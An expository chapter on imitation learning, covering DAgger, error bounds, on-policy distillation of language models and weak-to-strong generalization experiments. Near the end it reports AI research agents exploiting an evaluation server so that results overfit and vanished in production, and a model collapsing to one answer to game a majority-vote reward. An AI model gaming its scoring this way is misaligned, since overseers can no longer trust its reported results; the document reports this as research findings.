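Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert reaches, the model chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. If *J* is the average total cost of a run, then

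J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the model has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation it trained on, and the chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. After the mistake we know nothing about its behavior, so we have to assume that it gets the maximum penalty of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most *T*. The first mistake could come at any of *T* steps, and each adds at most ε × *T* to the average, so the total is at most *T*²ε.

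With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10. The model has about a 10% chance of making any mistake in a run, but one mistake may ruin every later step. The bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as though every mistake came at the start. If the model errs with the same probability at each step and incurs a loss of 1 at every step from its first mistake onward, the average extra loss is about 4.9. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the average would be 0.1.

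Some tasks behave almost this badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen for a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The formula applies to a model that tracks whether the number of heads in a series of coin flips is even or odd. The model always starts from the correct previous answer in training but from its own in use, so after one wrong update every answer is wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. With 100 flips and an error rate of 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 wrong answers on average.

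### Asking the expert about the model's own situations

More demonstrations do not help much if they all show the expert doing well. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects labels for situations the model gets into.

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first model on the recording.
2. The model performs the task, and engineers record the situations it reaches.
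3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action it would have taken there.
4. Engineers add the new labels to all the old ones and train a new model on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end they keep the model that does best in a separate test.

The engineers may also let the expert make some of the decisions during the early runs. Otherwise, a poor first model can spend a long time in situations that a better one would never reach, and labels for those situations are mostly wasted.

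Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering, and a very simple model learned to steer from a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round was one lap, or about 1,000 labels. With behaviour cloning, the number of falls per lap did not decrease as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which picks at random among the models from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

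In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each action. Behaviour cloning again stopped improving, often because Mario was stuck against an obstacle that the planner would have jumped from a good distance away. With DAgger, the planner labelled the stuck positions that the models reached, and the models learned to get out of them. On stages about 4,250 units long, Mario travelled 2,980 units on average when the model made all the decisions after the first round, and 3,030 when the planner made a share of the decisions that halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner helped by freeing Mario during the early runs, so the data contained fewer copies of the same stuck position.

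### The linear bound and its condition

Ross and colleagues proved that a model's extra cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the model rarely disagrees with the expert in the situations the model itself reaches. If ε is now the rate of disagreement in those situations,

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where *u* is the most that one different action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

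The proof starts with a run in which the expert makes every decision. We then hand the decisions to the model one at a time, from first to last. Each handover can raise the cost only if the model disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most *u*. The average probability of disagreement is ε, so after *T* handovers, when the model makes every decision, the cost has risen by at most *uT*ε.

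With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and *u* = 1, the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the bound for behaviour cloning. But *u* is small only if the expert can recover from the model's mistakes. If it takes five penalised steps to steer the kart back to the middle of the road, *u* is about 5 and the bound is 0.5. If one wrong turn sends the kart over the edge and ends the race, even the best driver can't recover, so *u* may be as high as 100, which makes the bound 10, the same as for behaviour cloning. (In the experiment, the game put the kart back on the track after each fall.) Similarly, an insurance assessor can apologise if the model asks for the same photograph twice, but may not be able to get the money back if the model has already paid a fraudster.

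The two bounds also define ε over different situations. A model that errs in 0.1% of the expert's situations might err in 1% of its own, which are messier, and its linear bound would then be 1 instead of 0.1. DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one of its models will do nearly as well in its own situations as the best single model could have done on all the data collected over those rounds. The remaining gap adds a term to the bound that does not grow with *T*. If the model is too simple to give the right answer in all those situations, further rounds will not reduce ε.

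DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert alike. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that such methods ignore how much worse some mistakes are than others. Drifting slightly on a wide road is penalized as much as turning off a cliff. A model that can't avoid all its mistakes may therefore learn to avoid minor ones while still making serious ones.

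Their remedy, which Daumé's slides call AggreVaTe, requires much more from the expert. The model plays for a while and stops. From that point, the engineers try every possible action, let the expert play on after each, and record the total loss. The model then learns which actions lead to high losses. In Mario, each of four buttons can be up or down, which gives 16 possible actions, so one complete label takes 16 runs by the expert. A planner in a simulator can do this, but a human assessor can hardly settle the same claim 16 times.

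### When longer tasks are no harder to copy

The quadratic bound is stated for a given error rate per step. But longer tasks provide more labels, since 100 recordings of a 100-step task contain 10,000 expert actions. The error rate per step may therefore fall as tasks get longer.

Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that this can remove the penalty for length altogether. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) describe this as a result about behaviour cloning with the log loss. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action, and it is also the usual loss for training language models.

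In a simplified case, the limit on the extra loss from imitating an expert doesn't depend on the number of steps. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and engineers have a million candidate rules, one of which matches the expert exactly. They record whole runs and discard every rule that departs from the expert anywhere in them. The arithmetic is the same as for the frozen pipes. After about 1,840 runs, there is a 99% chance that every surviving rule would match the expert throughout at least 99% of runs. If the total loss in a run is between 0 and 1, the extra loss is at most 0.01 on average, whether the run has ten steps or 10,000.

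This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound. If a rule departs from the expert once in 1% of 100-step runs, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the extra loss is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1. The rule's error rate is 0.0001 per step, so the quadratic bound is also 100² × 0.0001 = 1. The results differ because Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of recorded runs fixed.

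The result requires that the total penalty for a run not grow with its length, that one of the candidates match the expert or come very close, and that the model use the same rule at every step. If the model could choose a separate rule for each of 100 steps, from a million candidates each time, the same argument would require about 139,000 runs instead of 1,840. In the experiments by Foster and colleagues, which included Atari games, longer tasks did not increase the extra penalty.

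More laps of behaviour cloning made no difference in the kart game, which seems to be evidence against this. But the simple model, given only a tiny picture, probably could not have reproduced the person's steering with any number of laps. DAgger's advantage should be largest in such cases, where the model is bound to make some mistakes and has to learn to recover from them. Steering can also take any value on a scale, unlike button presses.

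### When actions lie on a continuous scale

A model that steers with a number between −1 and 1 will almost never choose exactly the expert's number. If we count every difference as a mistake, its error rate is 100% and the bound *T*²ε is uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a class of well-behaved functions, a learner can get within about 1/*n* of the right number after *n* examples and still be wrong every time by this count. They point out that both the quadratic and the horizon-free results depend on the learner being able to match the expert's actions exactly.

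For continuous actions we have to measure the size of the error instead, and it can grow exponentially with the number of steps, *T*. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which a model's error in use is at least on the order of 1.05^*T* times the error achievable on the expert's recordings, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This happens even though the effect of a small push dies away quickly in these tasks, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. The result holds for any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth model whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation.

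The reason is that the recordings may not show which way to correct an error. For example, two machines can have identical recordings because the expert never lets either of them drift sideways. On the first, a drift of *x* becomes 1.05*x* at the next step. On the second, it becomes −1.05*x*. A correction of −1.05*x* cancels the drift on the first machine but makes it −2.1*x* on the second. With no correction, the drift grows by 5% a step on both. Whatever fixed proportion of the drift the model uses as its correction, the drift grows by at least 5% a step on one of the machines, so a millimetre becomes about 13 centimetres within 100 steps.

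This simplified pair is unstable. In the stable systems of the main theorem, a model could keep the drift small by doing nothing, but then it would fail to imitate the expert in the situations that the recordings show. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained models on such a system, the models performed worse in use as training went on, even though their error on recordings not used for training fell. Random actions did better than every model they trained.

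More complicated models partly avoid the problem. With action chunking, which is common in robotics, the model chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing again. In the experiment, the error of models that did this did not grow exponentially, which Simchowitz and colleagues attribute to the system's stability during each chunk. More varied recordings of the expert can also help. If they cover the surrounding situations well enough, for example because someone adds random noise to the actions, plain behaviour cloning multiplies the error by a factor that grows only linearly with *T*. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies.

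If the system is unstable without the expert, recordings alone may never be enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the factor can then be as large as 2^*T*, again up to a ceiling, for every method that learns only from recordings. Their proof assumes that the system has enough dimensions and that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions.

Foster and colleagues' analysis applies to an insurer whose model chooses among a dozen standard letters, provided the model can learn to choose as the assessor does. The maker of a robot arm has to worry about the exponential result. It can vary its recordings, use action chunks, or ask the expert about situations the robot gets into.

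### Students that write and teachers that mark

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Its actions are discrete, so the exponential result does not apply directly. But a solution to a mathematics problem may be thousands of tokens long. If a student has a 0.1% chance of departing from the teacher at each token, it has about a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 5,000 tokens. Most of these departures are probably harmless, such as using a different word with the same meaning, but some lead to text the teacher would never have written.

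Ross and colleagues tried a small version of this in 2010, with a program that read handwritten words letter by letter. It got 82% of letters right when it read each one separately. With the previous letter as an added input, it got 83.6% right when trained only on correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger, which trained it on its own guesses. The gain was modest, perhaps because the previous guess is a small part of the program's input. A language model's own text can become most of its input.

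Ordinary distillation of a language model is behaviour cloning, because the student trains on texts that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual score:

log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 3%, the score is −3.0, and training makes the student less likely to write that token there. If the student gives it 30% and the teacher 90%, the score is +1.1 and the token becomes more likely. The teacher's probabilities depend on what the student has already written, including any mistakes, so the student gets feedback in the situations it actually reaches.

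On average, this training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the student and teacher swapped. The swap matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher fully. If the expert suggests leek soup 60% of the time and a tart 40%, a student that always suggests soup has a divergence of 0.51 in this direction but an infinite one in the other, because it gives the tart no probability. On-policy distillation therefore tends to make the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers and may lose some of the teacher's uncertainty.

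Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced a result by the developers of the Qwen3 models, in which this method matched the reasoning scores of reinforcement learning with a fraction of the compute. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, often with a single mark for a whole solution. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports 70% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, using 1,800 graphics-processor hours instead of 17,920. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a 50- to 100-fold saving, so the figure evidently depends on what one counts.

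These savings are relative to reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much accuracy on-policy distillation adds to training on the teacher's texts, or whether spending the same money on more of those texts would have helped as much. Engineers often use both methods, training the student first on the teacher's texts and then on its own, much as DAgger begins with a round of the expert's recordings. The theory gives good reason to expect the second stage to help, but the cost figures are weak evidence that it does.

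On-policy distillation also shares a weakness with DAgger. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls the token-by-token version myopic because it compares student and teacher separately at each point in the text. Suppose the teacher tends to solve a problem with geometry, which the student does very badly, but the student could have solved it with algebra. Scoring each token separately encourages the student to start on the geometry. Scoring the whole text would take the student's later mistakes into account, but this amounts to reinforcement learning with the teacher's scores as the reward. *On Policy Distillation* also reports that the token-by-token score is surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

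A teacher with extra information can also make its student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied models that act as their own teachers, where the teacher copy sees extra information such as the solution. Across five models trained to reason at length, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% in relative terms, which would take a model from 70% to about 58%. One possible reason is that a teacher that has seen the solution doesn't need the checking and backtracking that its student still needs. Extra information is not always a problem, since the Mario planner also saw more than its student and taught it well.

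### The price of keeping the expert

Behaviour cloning can use old recordings, so the expert doesn't have to take part in training. DAgger and on-policy distillation require the expert to answer new questions during training, because nobody can predict which situations the model will get into.

When the teacher is itself a model, consulting it mainly takes computing power. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training language models, lets engineers either run the teacher on a separate server that scores each text after the student finishes it, or load the teacher alongside the student and run it on every batch. Scoring a text is faster than writing one because the teacher can process all the tokens at once. Engineers can also request less information from the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares versions in which the teacher gives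 its probability for only the student's chosen token, for a short list of likely tokens, or for the whole vocabulary. The first is the most common and needs the least computation, but it doesn't show what the student should have written instead.

Wu, Han and Cai, in *Lightning OPD*, calculate the teacher's scores in advance so that the teacher doesn't have to run while the student learns from them. They report that this is four times faster than the standard method and brought a model with 8 billion parameters to 69.9% on the 2024 AIME in 30 hours of processor time. The method works only if the same teacher also wrote the texts for the first stage of training. The scores may also become less relevant as the student's writing changes.

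When the expert is a person, the price of labels can decide whether the project is worthwhile. The kart needed about 15,000 labels to stop falling off the track, which is little work if each label is a joystick movement. The same number from an insurer's assessor, at $20 each, would cost $300,000. The full $300,000 counts as label cost in the break-even formula, even if the insurer already has thousands of old verdicts on file. The insurer would also have to let a half-trained model write to customers, or simulate the customers.

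The labels don't transfer well to the next model either. *Efficient feedback* observes that different learners in a complex environment end up in different situations, so they need different data. An engineer may have to collect labels again for each new model, and even several times while training one. The old labels are still correct, but they describe how to recover from the old model's mistakes. Christiano considers this an especially important obstacle for counterfactual oversight. The cases he selects by coin flip do come from the machine's actual work, including situations caused by its own mistakes, but there are very few of them.

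## Weak-to-strong reasoning

In the methods described so far, a perfect copy of the expert would usually be a success, but not if the learner were more capable than the expert. For example, the assessor who never looks at soil reports might supervise a model that has already learned a lot about soil from engineering textbooks. If the model copied her perfectly, it would not use that knowledge.

Researchers call this arrangement weak-to-strong learning. The supervisor is weak only compared with the student, and the supervisor's answers may still be slow and expensive to get. If the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization. Weak-to-strong reasoning applies the same arrangement to problems that take several steps, such as math problems.

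The insurer wants the model to pay valid claims, as the assessor is trying to do, without repeating her mistakes. But training penalises every difference from her verdicts, including corrections. High agreement with her is therefore no longer a good sign by itself. If she is right 70% of the time, a perfect model agrees with her on at most 70% of claims, so one that agrees more often must have copied some of her mistakes.

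AI safety researchers study weak-to-strong reasoning because people may have to supervise systems that are better at the task than they are. For example, nobody can reliably check a million lines of complicated code written by a model.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models in place of human supervisors. The team, at OpenAI, followed three steps.

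1. They trained a small model on correct answers and recorded its answers to new inputs. These became the weak labels.
2. They trained a large model on the weak labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is called the strong ceiling.

They then measured how much of the gap between the small model and the ceiling the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

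In one of their smaller experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A student that used features from a much stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 41.5%, of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels. Another student, based on a less capable vision model, reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels but recovered 57.8% of its gap, because it reached just 63.7% with correct ones. The measure compares each student with its own accuracy on correct labels, so it doesn't show which of two students is more accurate.

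The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors on 22 sets of language questions about topics such as common sense and ethics. When trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap.

On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Smaller steps helped, with a small model supervising a medium-sized one, which then supervised a larger one. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is worrying because developers use such predictions as the reward when they train chatbots.

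Burns and colleagues also tried to stop students from copying their supervisors' mistakes. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term made small students slightly worse, and the team found no method that worked on all three kinds of task.

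Longer training on weak labels can make the student less accurate. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even before it had seen all the training data once. On the language questions, stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but the researchers could find the peak only by using the correct answers.

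### Random and systematic mistakes

How much a student can improve on its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor labels insurance claims and gets 20% of the verdicts wrong at random. About 80% of the labels for each kind of claim are then right, and a student that treats similar claims alike will learn the majority verdict. Among 25 similar claims, the chance that wrong labels outnumber right ones is about 1 in 2,700, so the student can be almost perfect.

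Now suppose she gets four kinds of claim right every time but refuses every claim for a leak from a neighbour's flat, because she misremembers the policy. Her error rate is still 20%. But all 25 labels for such leaks are "refuse", so the student learns to refuse them too. It has the same 80% accuracy as its supervisor, and more labels from her would only reinforce the mistake.

The student might still avoid the mistake if it had learned from other sources what such policies cover. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the strong network starts with knowledge of the task from earlier training and the weak labels draw that knowledge out. Brief training on the assessor's verdicts might likewise show the model what kind of decision she wants without overwriting what it already knows about leaks.

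Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of supervisor mistakes while keeping accuracy the same. In one test with science questions, the supervisors used only some of the features available to the students, so the students could reproduce the supervisors' answers exactly. These students improved very little on their supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisors, the students became much more accurate than the labels. In another test, the researchers put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, and students learned this pattern much faster than they learned the mistakes of a real weak model.

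The most extreme test made copying trivial by adding the weak model's answer to the end of every question. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and even with the confidence term it fell from about 80% to 4.6%.

An insurer choosing between two trainees as supervisors should therefore look at more than their accuracy. A trainee whose mistakes are scattered may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one who always gets the same kind of claim wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the more general point that the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another, because a student filters out some of its supervisor's errors and inherits others.

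For numerical answers, geometry gives an exact version of this idea. Suppose the student can represent the right answers, along with any average of two sets of answers that it can represent. If training finds the representable answers closest to the labels, then

weak supervisor's error ≥ student's error + disagreement between student and supervisor

where each term is an average squared difference. If the supervisor's error is 9 and the disagreement is 5, the student's error is at most 4. But if the student can fit every label exactly, the disagreement is zero and the formula promises no improvement. *Trust Functions* (2026) credits Charikar and colleagues (2024) with describing the student's gain as a misfit of this kind, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a version for probabilities. In both versions, the student improves on its supervisor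 because it is unable to reproduce some of her mistakes.

### When a student can correct its labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions for two kinds of improvement: correction, where the student correctly labels inputs that the supervisor labelled wrongly, and coverage expansion, where the student also does well on inputs that the supervisor left unlabelled, perhaps because of uncertainty.

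Both rely on neighbours, which are inputs that differ only slightly, such as a film review and a paraphrase of it. A student is robust at an input if it gives all the neighbours the same answer. In the simplest version of the theory, the student is robust almost everywhere.

Correction requires that wrongly labelled inputs have neighbours with correct labels. Consider inputs that all have the same right answer. Suppose that any large group containing a share *u* of the correctly labelled ones has neighbours among at least a share *cu* of the wrongly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues call this property expansion. If *c* is 0.8 and a robust student gets 95% of the correctly labelled inputs right, it must also get at least 76% of the wrongly labelled ones right, because it gives neighbours the same answer. If 20% of the labels are wrong, its error rate is at most

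0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.088

This student would have to give wrong answers to neighbouring inputs with correct labels in order to copy more of the supervisor's mistakes, and training penalises that. In the example of the leaks from a neighbour's flat, similar claims all have the same wrong label, so *c* is close to zero and the theory gives no guarantee.

Coverage expansion requires unlabelled inputs to have neighbours with correct labels. The student must also fit the labels well and be robust on the unlabelled inputs. Suppose any large group containing a share *m* of the unlabelled inputs has neighbours among at least 0.6*m* of the correctly labelled inputs. A student that gets a share *m* of the unlabelled inputs wrong then also gets at least 0.6*m* of the correctly labelled inputs wrong. If it gets only 6% of the correctly labelled inputs wrong, *m* is at most 10%.

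Real models are rarely robust everywhere, so Lang and colleagues also prove versions of their results for a student that usually gives an input the same answer as most of its neighbours. These versions require a stronger form of expansion that does not depend on a few unusual neighbours.

One test of the theory used film reviews and a very crude supervisor. The supervisor labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that looked only at these two words would reproduce the rule exactly. The student was instead a simple classifier trained on sentence features from a pretrained language model. Its error rates here are the worst of five runs.

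| True opinion | Wrong labels | Student's errors on labelled reviews | Student's errors on unlabelled reviews | Measured expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% | 0.50 |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference, limiting the student's error to at most 5% on negative reviews and 37% on positive ones. The student also did much better than guessing on the reviews without labels.

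Measuring expansion required correct labels, paraphrases written by language models, and a random search that may have missed the worst groups. The theory explains when a student should outperform its supervisor, but an engineer who has only the weak labels can't easily check whether the theory's conditions hold.

### Why weak solutions are hard to learn from

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) tested whether a large model can learn to solve mathematics problems from a small model's solutions. A solution is harder to copy or reject than a yes-or-no label because it has many steps, any of which may be wrong.

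The experiment used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, with the training problems split into two sets of 7,000. The weak model learned from the first set, which included correct solutions, and then wrote solutions for the second. The strong model, Llama 2 70B, received the problems in the second set but never their correct answers.

With Gemma 2B as the weak model, the weak model solved 25.2% of the test problems, and a strong model trained on all of its solutions solved 29.0%. The same strong model solved 56.5% without any training when its prompt included four of the weak model's solutions as examples. Training on all the solutions evidently made the strong model almost as inaccurate as the weak one.

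The averaging argument does not apply here because most of the labels are wrong. If Gemma does about as well on the training problems as on the test, three quarters of its solutions end in a wrong answer, and the student trains to reproduce every step of those solutions. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the student trained on all the weak solutions scored 10.0%, below its supervisor's 11.6%. Burns and colleagues' confidence term cannot fix this because it works only with a fixed list of possible answers, not with free text.

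### Selecting solutions by agreement

Yang and colleagues therefore selected the training data. They had the strong model solve each training problem with four solutions from the weak model in its prompt, and kept only the problems on which the two models reached the same final answer.

Agreement between the weak and strong models is good evidence that an answer is correct when there are many possible answers. Suppose the weak model is right 25% of the time and the strong one 56%, and their successes are independent. Both are right on 14% of problems and both are wrong on 33%. If two wrong answers match 5% of the time, the models agree on a wrong answer in another 1.65% of problems, so about 89% of the answers they agree on are correct. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so agreement is weaker evidence. It also fails as evidence if both models tend to misread a question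 in the same way.

The researchers trained three versions of the strong model: one on the selected solutions from the weak model, one on the strong model's own solutions to the same problems, and one on both. On GSM8K, they then repeated the procedure with solutions from the newly trained models.

With Gemma as the supervisor, the version trained on both kinds of solution reached 56.03%, which the paper reports as a gain of 26.99 points over training on all the weak solutions. That figure is correct, but it makes the method look better than it is, because the untrained model had already scored 56.48% with examples in its prompt. The best trained version reached 60.12%, only 3.64 points above the untrained model. Yang and colleagues continued with the version trained on both kinds of solution because it was more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts.

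### Learning from the weak model's mistakes

The next stage uses the solutions rejected during selection for preference training. This trains a model on pairs of solutions to the same problem, making the better solution in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

To build these pairs without knowing the correct answers, the researchers have the improved strong model solve each problem several times. If at least a set share of its attempts, such as 60%, reach the same answer, they treat that answer as correct and compare it with the weak model's. Otherwise they skip the problem.

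- If the weak model's answer is different, its solution becomes the worse one, and one of the strong model's majority solutions becomes the better one.
- If the answers match, the weak model's solution becomes the better one, and one of the strong model's minority solutions becomes the worse one.

In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model overlooked the word "twice", added 5 to 10 and answered 15. The strong model got 25 in two different ways. Pairing the wrong answer with a correct one shows the student the specific mistake to avoid.

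This stage raised the score with Gemma as supervisor from 56.03% to 64.52%, the reported gain of 8.49 points. The gains with two better supervisors were 3.57 and 2.57 points. The final model is about eight points better than the untrained model with weak examples in its prompt. But with hand-picked examples in its prompt, the untrained model reached 64.06%, almost as much as with both stages of training. The best argument for the training may be that good examples are hard to choose without correct answers.

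The weak model's mistakes seem to matter. When both solutions in each pair came from the strong model, with a different weak model as supervisor, accuracy fell by 0.22 points instead of rising by 3.57. Such pairs only train the model to prefer the answers it already gives most often.

On the competition problems, the same preference method lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points. A variant of it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points, to at most 17%. The strong model is often wrong on these problems, so its majority answer is unreliable.

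Yang and colleagues also tried a newer pair of models on OlympicArena, a set of very difficult problems. The score was 12.46% after training on all the weak solutions and 15.65% after both stages. On a test of 313 problems, that is the difference between 39 and 49 correct answers, which is too small to be strong evidence.

### Copying a weak reasoner's chain of thought

Reinforcement learning with checked answers makes models much better at reasoning, but a run can take thousands of GPU hours. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large model could get most of this benefit by imitating the chains of thought of a small model already trained this way.

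They report the reasoning gap recovered, which uses the same formula as Burns and colleagues' measure but takes the student's score after reinforcement learning as the ceiling. Their best-known figure, 94%, comes from testing a student with 7 billion parameters on MATH, where it scored 60.2% before training and 80.2% after reinforcement learning.

| | Teacher with 0.5 billion parameters | Teacher with 1.5 billion parameters |
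|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own score | 32.2% | 59.0% |
| Student trained on all chains of thought | 52.0% | 71.2% |
| Student trained only on those with correct final answers | 69.2% | 79.0% |

When trained only on the larger teacher's chains of thought that reached correct final answers, the student recovered (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0), or 94.3%, of the gap. But selecting these chains requires knowing the right answers, which reinforcement learning also uses. The result is evidence that known answers can be used with less compute, but it doesn't show that weak supervision is enough when nobody knows the answers.

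The results without this selection are more relevant to weak-to-strong supervision. The larger teacher was almost as accurate as the student, and its unselected reasoning still raised the student's score by 11 points. The smaller teacher's reasoning lowered it by 8 points. The reported recovery for the smaller teacher is still 41%, because the measure starts from the teacher's score instead of the student's score before training. Readers also need that earlier student score to interpret such a percentage.

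Yuan and colleagues argue that a teacher's ability to write well-organised reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy, and that even partly wrong reasoning can help. This may explain why their unselected data worked better than Yang and colleagues' did, since Yuan and colleagues' teachers had been trained specifically to reason at length. But the damage done by the smallest teacher suggests that accuracy matters too. The savings also depend on the teacher having already been trained with reinforcement learning, although this training takes less compute for a small model.

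### Learning from wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning can use weak supervision. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers, then weakened the supervision by using very few training problems, rewarding wrong answers on some problems, or replacing correct answers with signals from the model itself. They tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs (networks of connected points).

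A small Qwen model specialised in mathematics, trained on only eight problems, gained 29.7 points on a standard mathematics test before its training reward levelled off. A Llama model twice its size gained 10.8 points. The Llama model learned the problems faster, in 55 steps rather than 302, apparently because it was memorising them.

The researchers created wrong rewards by replacing the correct answer to some problems with the model's most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated wrong answers on up to 30% of problems. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models did clearly worse once 50% were wrong, as did the Qwen models on the graph puzzles.

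This tolerance is impressive, but the researchers chose the affected problems at random, so the wrong rewards did not all fall on one kind of problem, as they would with a supervisor who misunderstands a topic. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random rewards sometimes did as well as correct ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice at something the model could already do, rather than from the supervision.

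Rewards that did not use correct answers at all worked much less well. Rewarding a model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts helped only the models specialised in mathematics. One Qwen model improved for a while and then collapsed, because it learned to give the same answer every time so that its attempts always matched. Rewarding models for certainty failed in every case.

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that would predict, before reinforcement learning began, whether a model would succeed. The better predictor was faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer. On mathematics, Llama gave correct answers that did not follow from its own reasoning more often than Qwen did. Another language model judged faithfulness, so the measurement may contain errors. Variety in a model's answers did not predict success, since Llama's answers were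 more varied than Qwen's.

They then trained a Llama model on 43,500 problems with full worked reasoning. This made its reasoning more faithful and allowed it to later learn from eight problems or from its own majority vote. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did neither. The model learned best if it had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and when 70% of the answers were wrong, it improved substantially only if it had received both kinds of training.

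But the researchers had selected worked reasoning that led to correct answers, so the weak supervision was enough only after a good deal of strong supervision. An insurer that wants to rely on an overworked assessor's hasty verdicts may first have to train its model on carefully reasoned assessments.

### Automating the search for better methods

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its language model, Claude, could find better training methods. According to Import AI (2026), AI agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion.

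According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. AI agents recovered 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. If a method found this way worked generally, weak-to-strong supervision would be inexpensive.

However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production. The agents could have a server score their attempts, so they could keep trying until they found a method that suited these particular models and data. The 97% therefore shows how well a method can do when its attempts are scored by someone who knows the right answers. Anthropic also reports that the agents exploited the scoring in ways its researchers had not expected, and says the main need is good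 metrics that resist such overfitting.

### Models in place of people

The main objection to this research is that none of it tests a person supervising a more capable system. Small models, a rule about two words, or deliberately corrupted answers are used in place of the person. The tasks also have known answers, whereas the supervision problem is most serious when nobody knows the answer.

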